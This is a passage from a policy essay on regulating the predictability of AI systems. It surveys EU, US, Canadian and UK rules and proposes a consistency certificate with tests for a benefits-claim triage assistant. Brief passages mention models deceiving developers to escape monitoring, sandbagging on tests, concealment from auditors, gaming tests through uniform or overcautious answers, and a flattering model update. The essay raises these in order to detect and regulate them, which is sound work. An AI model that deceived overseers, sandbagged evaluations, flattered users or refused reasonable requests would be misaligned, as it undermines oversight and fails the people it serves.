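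Article 15 also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. A regulator could argue that a changed answer after a harmless rewording is such an inconsistency. But the article mentions neither rewording nor repeated runs, so a provider could dispute that reading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the related ones for general-purpose models.

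Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a numerical threshold for accuracy. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. A buyer can therefore check a claim of 85% accuracy, but the Act does not specify whether 85% is enough or whether the provider should have tested more than one wording of each request.

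Other articles deal with changes and explanations:

| Provision | What it requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Output the deployer can interpret, and instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and planned changes | The deployer |
| Article 14 | Means to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | The people who oversee the system |
| Article 43 | A new assessment after a substantial modification | The assessor, often the provider itself |
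| Article 86 | A clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require that people understand a system well enough to use and oversee it, but do not require an explanation of how the model works internally. A provider could comply with a scorecard that anyone can read, or with an opaque network and good documentation of when it fails. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust automated output too much. Being able to predict the system's behaviour would help them do so, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how predictable it is.

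Article 86 is closer to the right Vredenburgh defends. It covers most Annex III uses and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the decision as a whole. The welfare office in the earlier example, which used an opaque program only to choose files for review, could comply by explaining that role and giving the officer's reasons. Complying would be harder if the program had in effect made the decision.

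Under Article 43, a substantial modification is broadly a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment, or a change to the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For most Annex III uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so they are also the first to judge whether an update is big enough to require a new one.

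### Systems built on another company's model

Many high-risk systems will contain another company's model, whose updates the system's provider does not control. EU rules, as amended in July 2026 by Regulation 2026/1744, require the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

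The amended text does not expressly require the supplier to announce updates. A company that sells hiring software would have to negotiate for advance notice, or argue that it cannot comply without that notice. Chauvin and colleagues detected many unannounced changes, so a contract clause requiring notice would be safer than a general promise of help.

When one company turns another's ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give access for testing. This is the Act's most direct duty to share knowledge of how a system fails. But a provider can avoid it with a single sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

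The same regulation added a ban that depends more directly on how a system behaves. Since 2 December 2026, companies have not been allowed to sell AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if their design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they lack adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

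"Reproducible" suggests that an authority would need to show that a result was not a one-off. Repeated runs are an obvious way to show this, but the regulation gives no number. If a prompt succeeds once in ten attempts, most people would probably call the outcome reproducible. One success in 10,000 is harder to classify, especially for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

### When the duties apply

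Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 15. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The late arrival of technical standards was one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that a rejected applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

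If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply to its provider and deployer only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private companies. A bank could in principle keep an old credit model indefinitely without meeting Article 15. This gives companies a reason to leave a system unchanged, which helps to keep its behaviour stable but also preserves its faults.

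Enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the duties. The European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems in which the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, with exceptions including medical devices and critical infrastructure. The Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain it, and some kinds of refusal carry daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Officials could use that access to test how a system responds to reworded or repeated prompts, which the Act does not require providers to do.

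### The standards that are still missing

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, documents that describe how to meet a legal requirement. A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the European Commission, that public authorities must prove the provider has broken the law. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. The two bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and their second in August 2025.

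CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the EU's Official Journal. It covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists consistency as one of the standard's benefits, but this means consistency in how companies develop and maintain their systems. An auditor could confirm that a company plans its tests, keeps records and investigates complaints without learning how often its system changes its answers.

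Work on accuracy and robustness is much less advanced. The two topics were once due to share Part 2 of a standard called EN 18229. The German standards institute's page for that part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title but describes a standard on transparency. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the draft of Part 2 as "Transparency" and listed no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness on 4 August 2026.

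That left just under 16 months before Article 15 applies to Annex III systems. The quality management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to its publication in the Official Journal, although the new projects may be able to reuse earlier drafts. If the new standards are late, providers will still have to comply with Article 15, but each will have to argue that its own tests are adequate. One series of international standards already covers the robustness of neural networks, and a document in preparation covers the evaluation of language systems. These could help, but following them would not give providers the presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted them for that purpose.

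Even finished standards may not contain a general limit on errors or inconsistency. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a standard for all sectors cannot set one, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the test methods, which could include different seeds and prompt variations, and that sector-specific standards set the limits. This division is sensible, but a hospital or bank may have to wait for its sector's standard before it has a limit to enforce.

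### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can attach numerical limits to medical device updates through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes an authorised device, but with a plan it can have certain changes authorised in advance. Plans are optional, and section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives them an explicit legal basis.

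FDA's final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact. FDA officials explained how these parts fit together in a January 2025 webinar on an earlier version of the guidance with the same structure.

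Suppose a company sells a program that marks suspected wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. The authorised version finds 90% of fractures and clears 85% of healthy wrists. The company wants to keep improving the program with X-rays from more hospitals, so it submits a plan for these changes with its application to sell the program.

1. The description of modifications states each planned change and the performance the company expects. Here, the company will retrain the same network on new wrist X-rays, and the result must find at least 90% of fractures and clear at least 85% of healthy wrists.
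2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release the change. It will test each new version on 1,000 wrists with fractures and 1,000 without, none of them used in training. The version must meet both limits for every brand of X-ray machine in the test.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Retraining might help patients at the new hospitals but make the program worse at reading images from older machines. The separate results for each brand are there to catch this.

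FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the company checks that each update is included in the description, follows the protocol's methods and meets its limits. If so, the company can release the update without another FDA review, and it records the change and its reasoning in its quality system.

Suppose the company retrains the network on X-rays from five more hospitals. The new version finds 930 of the 1,000 fractures, clears 870 of the 1,000 healthy wrists, and meets both limits for every brand, so the update fits the plan.

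The company then teaches the program to find ankle fractures, and it finds 93% of those too. This update falls outside the plan regardless of its accuracy, because the description covers only wrists. The company has to assess the change under the ordinary rules and will probably need a new submission. A retrained wrist program that cleared only 82% of healthy wrists would also fall outside the plan, because it would fail the second question.

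Other rules keep a series of small changes from escaping review. FDA authorises a plan together with a particular version of a device, and if the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again for the modified device. Manufacturers can get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan, so updates that FDA never examined cannot become the benchmark for the next product.

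The plan lets FDA hold a manufacturer to a specific promise without setting one limit for all of medicine. The manufacturer proposes the numbers for its own device, and FDA decides whether they are good enough. But the protection depends on what the protocol measures. The successful update could have missed 40 fractures that the old version found and still passed, unless the protocol also limited negative flips.

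Language models fit this procedure less easily. A manufacturer that runs its own copy of a model can describe in advance how it will retrain the model. If its device sends requests to a commercial model, the manufacturer cannot describe changes that the model's provider has not announced. It would need a fixed snapshot of the model and the provider's promise to keep that snapshot available for as long as hospitals used the device.

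### Model-risk rules for banks and insurers

Bank regulators have long treated errors in models as a financial risk. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on models ranging from credit scores to loss forecasts. The regulators expected banks to have each model's assumptions challenged by people who had not built it, to compare its forecasts with what later happened, and to keep monitoring it in use. They expected the same for models bought from outside suppliers.

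SR 11-7 contained something close to a rewording test. It recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank makes small changes to a model's inputs and checks that the outputs stay within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in the outputs could be a sign that the model was unstable. The guidance was written for numerical models, where a small change is easy to define, such as a 1% increase in a borrower's income. With a language model, someone has to decide which rewordings count as small. The guidance also left each bank to define the expected range.

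US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in 2026, but it still shows that supervisors can expect institutions to test a model's stability without prescribing a particular test. Banks also had to examine how the model worked and judge whether its design was conceptually sound, which is much easier to do for a scorecard than for a large language model.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. It explicitly includes AI, covers models from design to retirement, and calls for more scrutiny of models that pose more risk. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes these companies' task as proving to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

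The old US guidance and the Canadian guideline both place the duty on the institution that uses the model. A bank that buys a chatbot cannot pass responsibility to the developer, so it has to test the product or get adequate evidence from the seller. Large banks may have enough bargaining power to get that evidence, but a small insurer may have to rely on its own tests of a service that the provider can change without notice.

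The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* in October 2026 to give firms examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision, its contact with the industry, and schemes in which firms test AI with its support. It had updated the page by 1 December. Examples are much quicker to revise than laws, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But a firm whose system differs from those in the examples has to judge for itself how closely they apply.

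### Rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. No harmonised standard supports these duties, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one, according to European Parliament Research. Developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

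The code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each covered model, describing its risks and how they intend it to behave. They must update the report when a change seriously weakens their grounds for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. The code gives customers no general right to be told when a model's ordinary answers have changed. The code also calls for evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that another researcher should get the same result from the same evaluation. An evaluation can meet this standard even if it finds that the model often contradicts itself.

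Much of the code concerns how companies organise their work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements function. Clear responsibility could help with decisions like OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But Commitment 8 sets no limit on how much a model's behaviour may change.

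California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

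SB 53 does not require developers to test whether a model gives the same answer to reworded or repeated requests. It does require reports on modified models, but a developer can describe a model's uses and catastrophic risks without listing what it now does differently. A developer could therefore release an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users without a specific warning under either the code or SB 53, if it judged that the update did not affect the risks those rules cover.

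## What a predictability requirement could specify

None of these laws contains a complete test of predictability, so a regulator who wanted one would have to write it. Every part would have to be definite enough to check. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* points out that a requirement nobody can check offers no effective protection.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate of consistency should identify the model, prompts, tools and environment it covers, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes for certificates that cap how independently an agent may act. It should also name the serving stack, since changes to it can alter a model's answers.

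The certificate also needs to specify an operating domain. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts a company's customer service chatbot, which has a limited domain, with a general chatbot like ChatGPT, which has an unbounded one. It recommends checking that a limited system answers accurately inside its domain and declines questions outside it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving a description of the domain from data, so that engineers can also use the description to detect when a system is leaving the domain.

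The regulator then decides which behaviour must stay constant and what the tester will vary. Bisconti and Galisai argue that reproducibility in AI should mean stable measurements, not identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the seeds and software versions for a baseline, then vary conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results change.

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can change them to suit the results. Where a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, it suggests a "hard gate", which a system passes only if it has no failures in the test. In other cases, developers can compare the system with human staff, similar products or its own previous version. IMDA also allows them to relax a threshold after the test if they document good reasons. That is sensible for a company testing its own product, but an applicant for a certificate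 should not be able to relax a threshold after seeing its results.

The sample has to be large enough to support the threshold. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, 200 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. IMDA also says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but that many would give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

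The tester should not depend on the developer's goodwill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the companies they examine and that their pay never depend on the result. They add that these rules may not be enough, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. They want research into ways of paying auditors that avoid this incentive.

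Finally, the certificate has to state when it ends. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes suspending or revoking approval after a serious incident, when evidence turns out to be wrong or incomplete, when the system changes beyond its approved scope, or when regulators change their limits. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically after a material change, but they note that there is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count as material. Bisconti and Galisai would have the provider write down a decision rule in advance, which at least prevents an argument about each update afterwards.

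### An illustration: sorting benefit claims

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 disability claims each working day, or 250,000 a year. An assistant built on a language model reads each claim and puts it in an urgent, incomplete or routine queue. Officers read urgent claims the same day, request missing documents for incomplete ones, and reach routine ones within three weeks. An officer decides every claim. About 2% of claims are urgent, for instance because the claimant has no money for food or mentions suicide. The severe error is putting an urgent claim in the routine queue.

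Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a comparable system for letters. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record from November 2025, the system reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help. Staff review the flagged letters, and the system does not help decide who receives benefits. Its developers tested it on at least 15 artificial documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Staff then checked its outputs daily in a controlled trial. Fifteen documents for each of eight kinds of vulnerability would make 120, and a perfect score on those would support an upper bound of 2.5% on the miss rate. The record lists the model version as "N/A", so an outsider could not tell whether an update had replaced the tested model. But DWP kept its existing procedures, so a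 missed letter still gets ordinary handling.

A certificate for the invented assistant might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certified object | One model snapshot, its instructions, the program that reads scanned forms, and the serving stack, each with a version number |
| Operating domain | New claims for one disability benefit, in English, legible and no longer than 20 pages; all others go to an officer unsorted |
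| Constant behaviour | The choice of queue; the wording of any summary may vary |
| Variation | Four rewordings of each claim that experienced officers have approved, and repeated runs at busy and quiet times |
| Tester | A laboratory that the office pays, and that keeps the test claims secret from the developer |
| End of approval | Twelve months, or sooner if the certified object, the claim form or the benefit rules change; a severe error suspends approval until the tester has investigated |

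The metrics, thresholds and sample sizes belong to the individual tests:

| Test | What the tester does | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Runs 1,000 randomly chosen past claims in their original wording and four others | At least 962 claims go to the correct queue in all five wordings |
| Repeat run | Runs the 1,000 original claims ten times each | No more than 12 claims ever change queue |
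| Severe errors | Runs 3,000 past urgent claims | None goes to the routine queue |
| Overcaution | Counts how many of the 1,000 random claims go to the urgent queue | No more than 50 |
| Update gate | Runs the old and new versions on the same claims | The new version passes every test above and wrongly sorts no more than 1% of the claims that the old version sorted correctly |

The rewordings might add spelling mistakes, replace medical terms with everyday ones, change the order of the facts or include irrelevant details. Two experienced officers decide the correct queue for every claim without seeing the assistant's answer. If they disagree, the claim doesn't count towards the pass mark, and the tester reports the assistant's results on it separately, because no answer to it is clearly wrong.

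The urgent claims need their own sample because they are rare. A random sample would have to include about 150,000 claims to contain 3,000 urgent ones.

The update gate works like the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, with an added limit on negative flips. The tester compares the queue that each version chooses most often in ten runs, so that ordinary variation between runs does not count as a flip. The same limit should apply separately to groups such as handwritten claims, if the sample contains enough of them. With only 50, a single flip would be 2%.

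### What a pass would establish

Each pass mark, if met, supports a conclusion with 95% confidence about future claims that resemble the sample. More than 95% of claims would go to the correct queue in all five wordings. Fewer than 2% would change queue over ten runs. At most 0.1% of urgent claims would go to the routine queue.

The office receives about 5,000 urgent claims a year, so the last limit still allows about five people a year to wait up to three weeks for urgent help. The office would have to decide whether that is better than what its staff achieve without the assistant.

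Good systems can also fail the test for severe errors. An assistant that misses one urgent claim in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would fail it 78% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer, but the office receives only 20 urgent claims a day and would need about seven months to collect even 3,000 new ones. If the developer updates its model more often than that, the office has to reuse old claims, and the results become less convincing each time the developer learns how its model did on those claims.

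A pass would leave other questions open. Past records identify a claim as urgent only if somebody noticed that it was, so an assistant could pass while missing the same people that officers used to miss. Claimants might discover a phrase that sends any claim to the urgent queue. A change in the economy could cause kinds of hardship that the old claims did not describe. The repeat-run test could also fail to detect occasional errors, since a claim that goes to the wrong queue in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of going to the same queue in all ten. And these tests do not measure whether officers decide claims correctly once they read them.

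Regular checks during use can reveal large failures but not rare ones. Suppose officers reread 20 randomly chosen routine claims every day. If the assistant began to miss half of all urgent claims, they would find a missed claim about every five days. If it missed only five a year, they would probably find none.

### Duties for now and certificates for later

Regulators could impose several duties without waiting for better science or for proof that a system is safe. They could require developers to publish their test results, including failed attempts, with the number of prompt wordings and runs. They could also require developers to tell customers before changing a model snapshot, its instructions or its serving stack, and to keep the old snapshot available while customers test the new one.

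Organisations could also keep logs that allow investigators to replay a decision. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should define what these logs contain. Privacy is an obstacle because benefit claims contain medical details. DWP removes personal data before its system analyses a letter, and afterwards deletes the data used for classification. It also gives each document a reference number that staff can use to find the original in a separate archive. A replay log could store that number with the software versions and settings, so that only an authorised investigator could combine them with the original letter.

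Stronger assurance depends on access that few auditors have. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Length and access | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing from outside | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Available | $300,000 to $600,000 |
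| 2 | Months, with some internal access and staff interviews | Long-running concealment; problems in systems not sampled | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

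The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed large investments that had yet to begin. Certifying that a leading model has no hidden dangerous behaviour would need at least that much access, and even then auditors could not prove it. They also could not prove that thousands of agents will behave well together, because testers have no random sample of such situations.

Governments are nevertheless starting to rely on auditors. In September 2026, California enacted laws creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In December, the White House announced that AI companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI,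 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), surveys further proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry.

Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a good reason to start with duties of disclosure and notice, which remain useful whichever tests auditors later adopt. It is a weaker objection to certifying a narrow product such as the claims assistant, because its tests measure only which queue it chooses.

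### A model with no bounded domain

The same parts become much harder to fill in for a general-purpose model:

| Part | Claims assistant | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Certified object | One snapshot with fixed instructions | One snapshot to which many customers add their own instructions and tools |
| Operating domain | Claims for one benefit | Whatever users ask |
| Constant behaviour | The choice of queue | Different for every task |
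| Sample | Past claims, which the office holds | Past conversations, which the provider holds and which cover only earlier uses |
| Severe error | An urgent claim in the routine queue | A list that nobody can complete |

*Directions of Technical Innovation* treats certifying use cases as an open research problem, even for something as specific as where a self-driving car can drive safely. A regulator could certify the products that customers build instead of the underlying model, and require the model's developer to supply what those certificates depend on, such as stable snapshots and notice of changes. The benefits office could then certify its assistant without anyone certifying the model for poetry or legal advice.

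This would not help someone who uses the chatbot directly. For them, a regulator could test topics with serious consequences, such as requests from people who may harm themselves. IMDA would require zero failures on such topics, but it acknowledges that a model that passes may still give a harmful answer in an unusual case. The certificate should therefore name the topic and the test, and the developer should not be allowed to advertise it as approval of the whole model.

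### Gaming, cost and delay

Developers may train a model to pass the test without making it more dependable in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and having companies promise not to store them or train on them. Auditors can also plant canary data, distinctive material that lets them check later whether a model was trained on the test. They can register their methods and pass marks before starting, so that neither side can choose a convenient measure afterwards. Training on other genuine claims is legitimate, because a model that learns to sort them in any wording has the skill the test is meant to measure.

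A cruder way to try to pass is to give the same cautious answer every time. An assistant that put every claim in the urgent queue would never change its answer or commit a severe error, but it would be useless. It would fail the rewording test, which requires the correct queue, and exceed the limit on overcaution. A developer could still exploit the rule that sends claims outside the domain to an officer, by having the assistant declare difficult claims illegible. The tester should therefore count every unnecessary referral as a wrong answer. IMDA similarly recommends testing whether a system's safeguards make it refuse reasonable requests.

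Uniform answers are undesirable in some work, such as when a novelist asks for ten different opening lines. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same steps on every run may be less desirable in creative tasks, and they let users leave that measure out of the score. A certificate can allow for variation by fixing only the behaviour that matters. The claims assistant may summarise a letter differently each time as long as the queue stays the same, and a writing tool might need only a hard gate on illegal content.

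Cost is a more serious objection. The tests in the illustration require about 18,000 runs of the model for each version, which is cheap, but people have to prepare the claims. If two officers each spend ten minutes on every one of 4,000 claims and two minutes on every one of 4,000 rewordings, the work takes 1,600 hours, about a year for one full-time employee. A small developer could not easily pay for that, and would also need access to confidential claims. The benefits office is better placed to build the test once and use it for every company that wants to sell the office an assistant.

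Small developers can do some of the work themselves. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes researchers who assessed their own program for recognising facial emotions, using a public catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered only reliability and fairness. They first found that they lacked adequate data to judge fairness between demographic groups, then improved the program and assessed it again. They found this gap without an outside auditor, but they were also judging their own work. IMDA suggests that organisations with little money run the full test once and repeat only a targeted part of it, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. This saves money on finding faults, but the repeated part is not a random sample, so it cannot be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

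Retesting could also delay an urgent security update. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a faster renewal for minor updates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns machines controlled partly by AI, suggests that a new component may need only local checks if it still meets its agreed specification. It is hard to know beforehand which updates to a language model are minor. IMDA warns that changing a system's instructions to fix one kind of failure may cause another, and advises rerunning the full test.

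An emergency route could allow for both concerns. The office could install a security fix as soon as the new version had sorted 300 secret urgent claims without a severe error, which supports an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such errors. The full tests would follow within 30 days, and approval would end if the new version failed them. If the new version failed the short test, the office could switch the assistant off and have officers skim every new claim for signs of urgency. A hospital or power company that could not work without its AI system would need a tested fallback before it received a certificate.

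### When to require explanations as well

Tests of behaviour and explanations verify different things:

| Question | Behaviour only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result change with wording or between runs? | Yes, for cases like those tested | Only if the model is simple enough to read | Yes, for cases like those tested |
| How often do severe errors occur? | An upper bound | No | An upper bound |
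| Can a person challenge a decision? | Only by showing that the result is wrong | Yes, if the reasons are the real ones | Yes, and tests can help show whether the reasons are real |
| Does the system rely on a misleading shortcut? | Only if the test includes cases where the shortcut fails | Sometimes | More likely to find out |
| Does it behave differently outside the test? | No | Not reliably | Some evidence, but no proof |

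Behavioural tests are enough for the claims assistant as long as an officer reads every claim and gives reasons for every decision. If the assistant began to reject claims itself, Vredenburgh's case for giving people reasons would apply. Under Rudin's rule, the office should use a readable scorecard if one sorted claims as well as the assistant, though it would still need to test how often the scorecard missed an urgent claim.

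Testers can look for shortcuts without understanding the model's internal workings. For example, the assistant might recognise urgent claims mainly by a hospital's letterhead. A tester could remove the letterhead and see whether the queue changes. IMDA recommends testing a system's components separately, because a system may give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

Evidence from inside the model is worth the effort of collecting when a hidden fault could do great harm and the model may be able to recognise when it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues would use it from level 2 upwards, partly to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid triggering safety rules). Bisconti and Galisai note that for many AI systems nobody can offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. A regulator should therefore require internal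 evidence in addition to behavioural tests, and a clean internal scan should not excuse a developer from any of those tests.
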